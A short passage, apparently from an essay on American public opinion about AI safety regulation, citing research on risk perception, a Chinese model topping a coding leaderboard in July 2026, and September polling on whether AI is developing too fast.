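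Opinion could also change quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally prefer safety more strongly, and they compare this with nuclear power, where accidents changed what people wanted from regulators. A serious accident in an American hospital would probably increase the demand for rules. A Chinese breakthrough might reduce it, if it frightened people more than AI itself did. A Chinese model topped a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, but this was only a mild test, since very few Americans can have been following the leaderboard. In September, 64 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, still thought AI was developing too fast.
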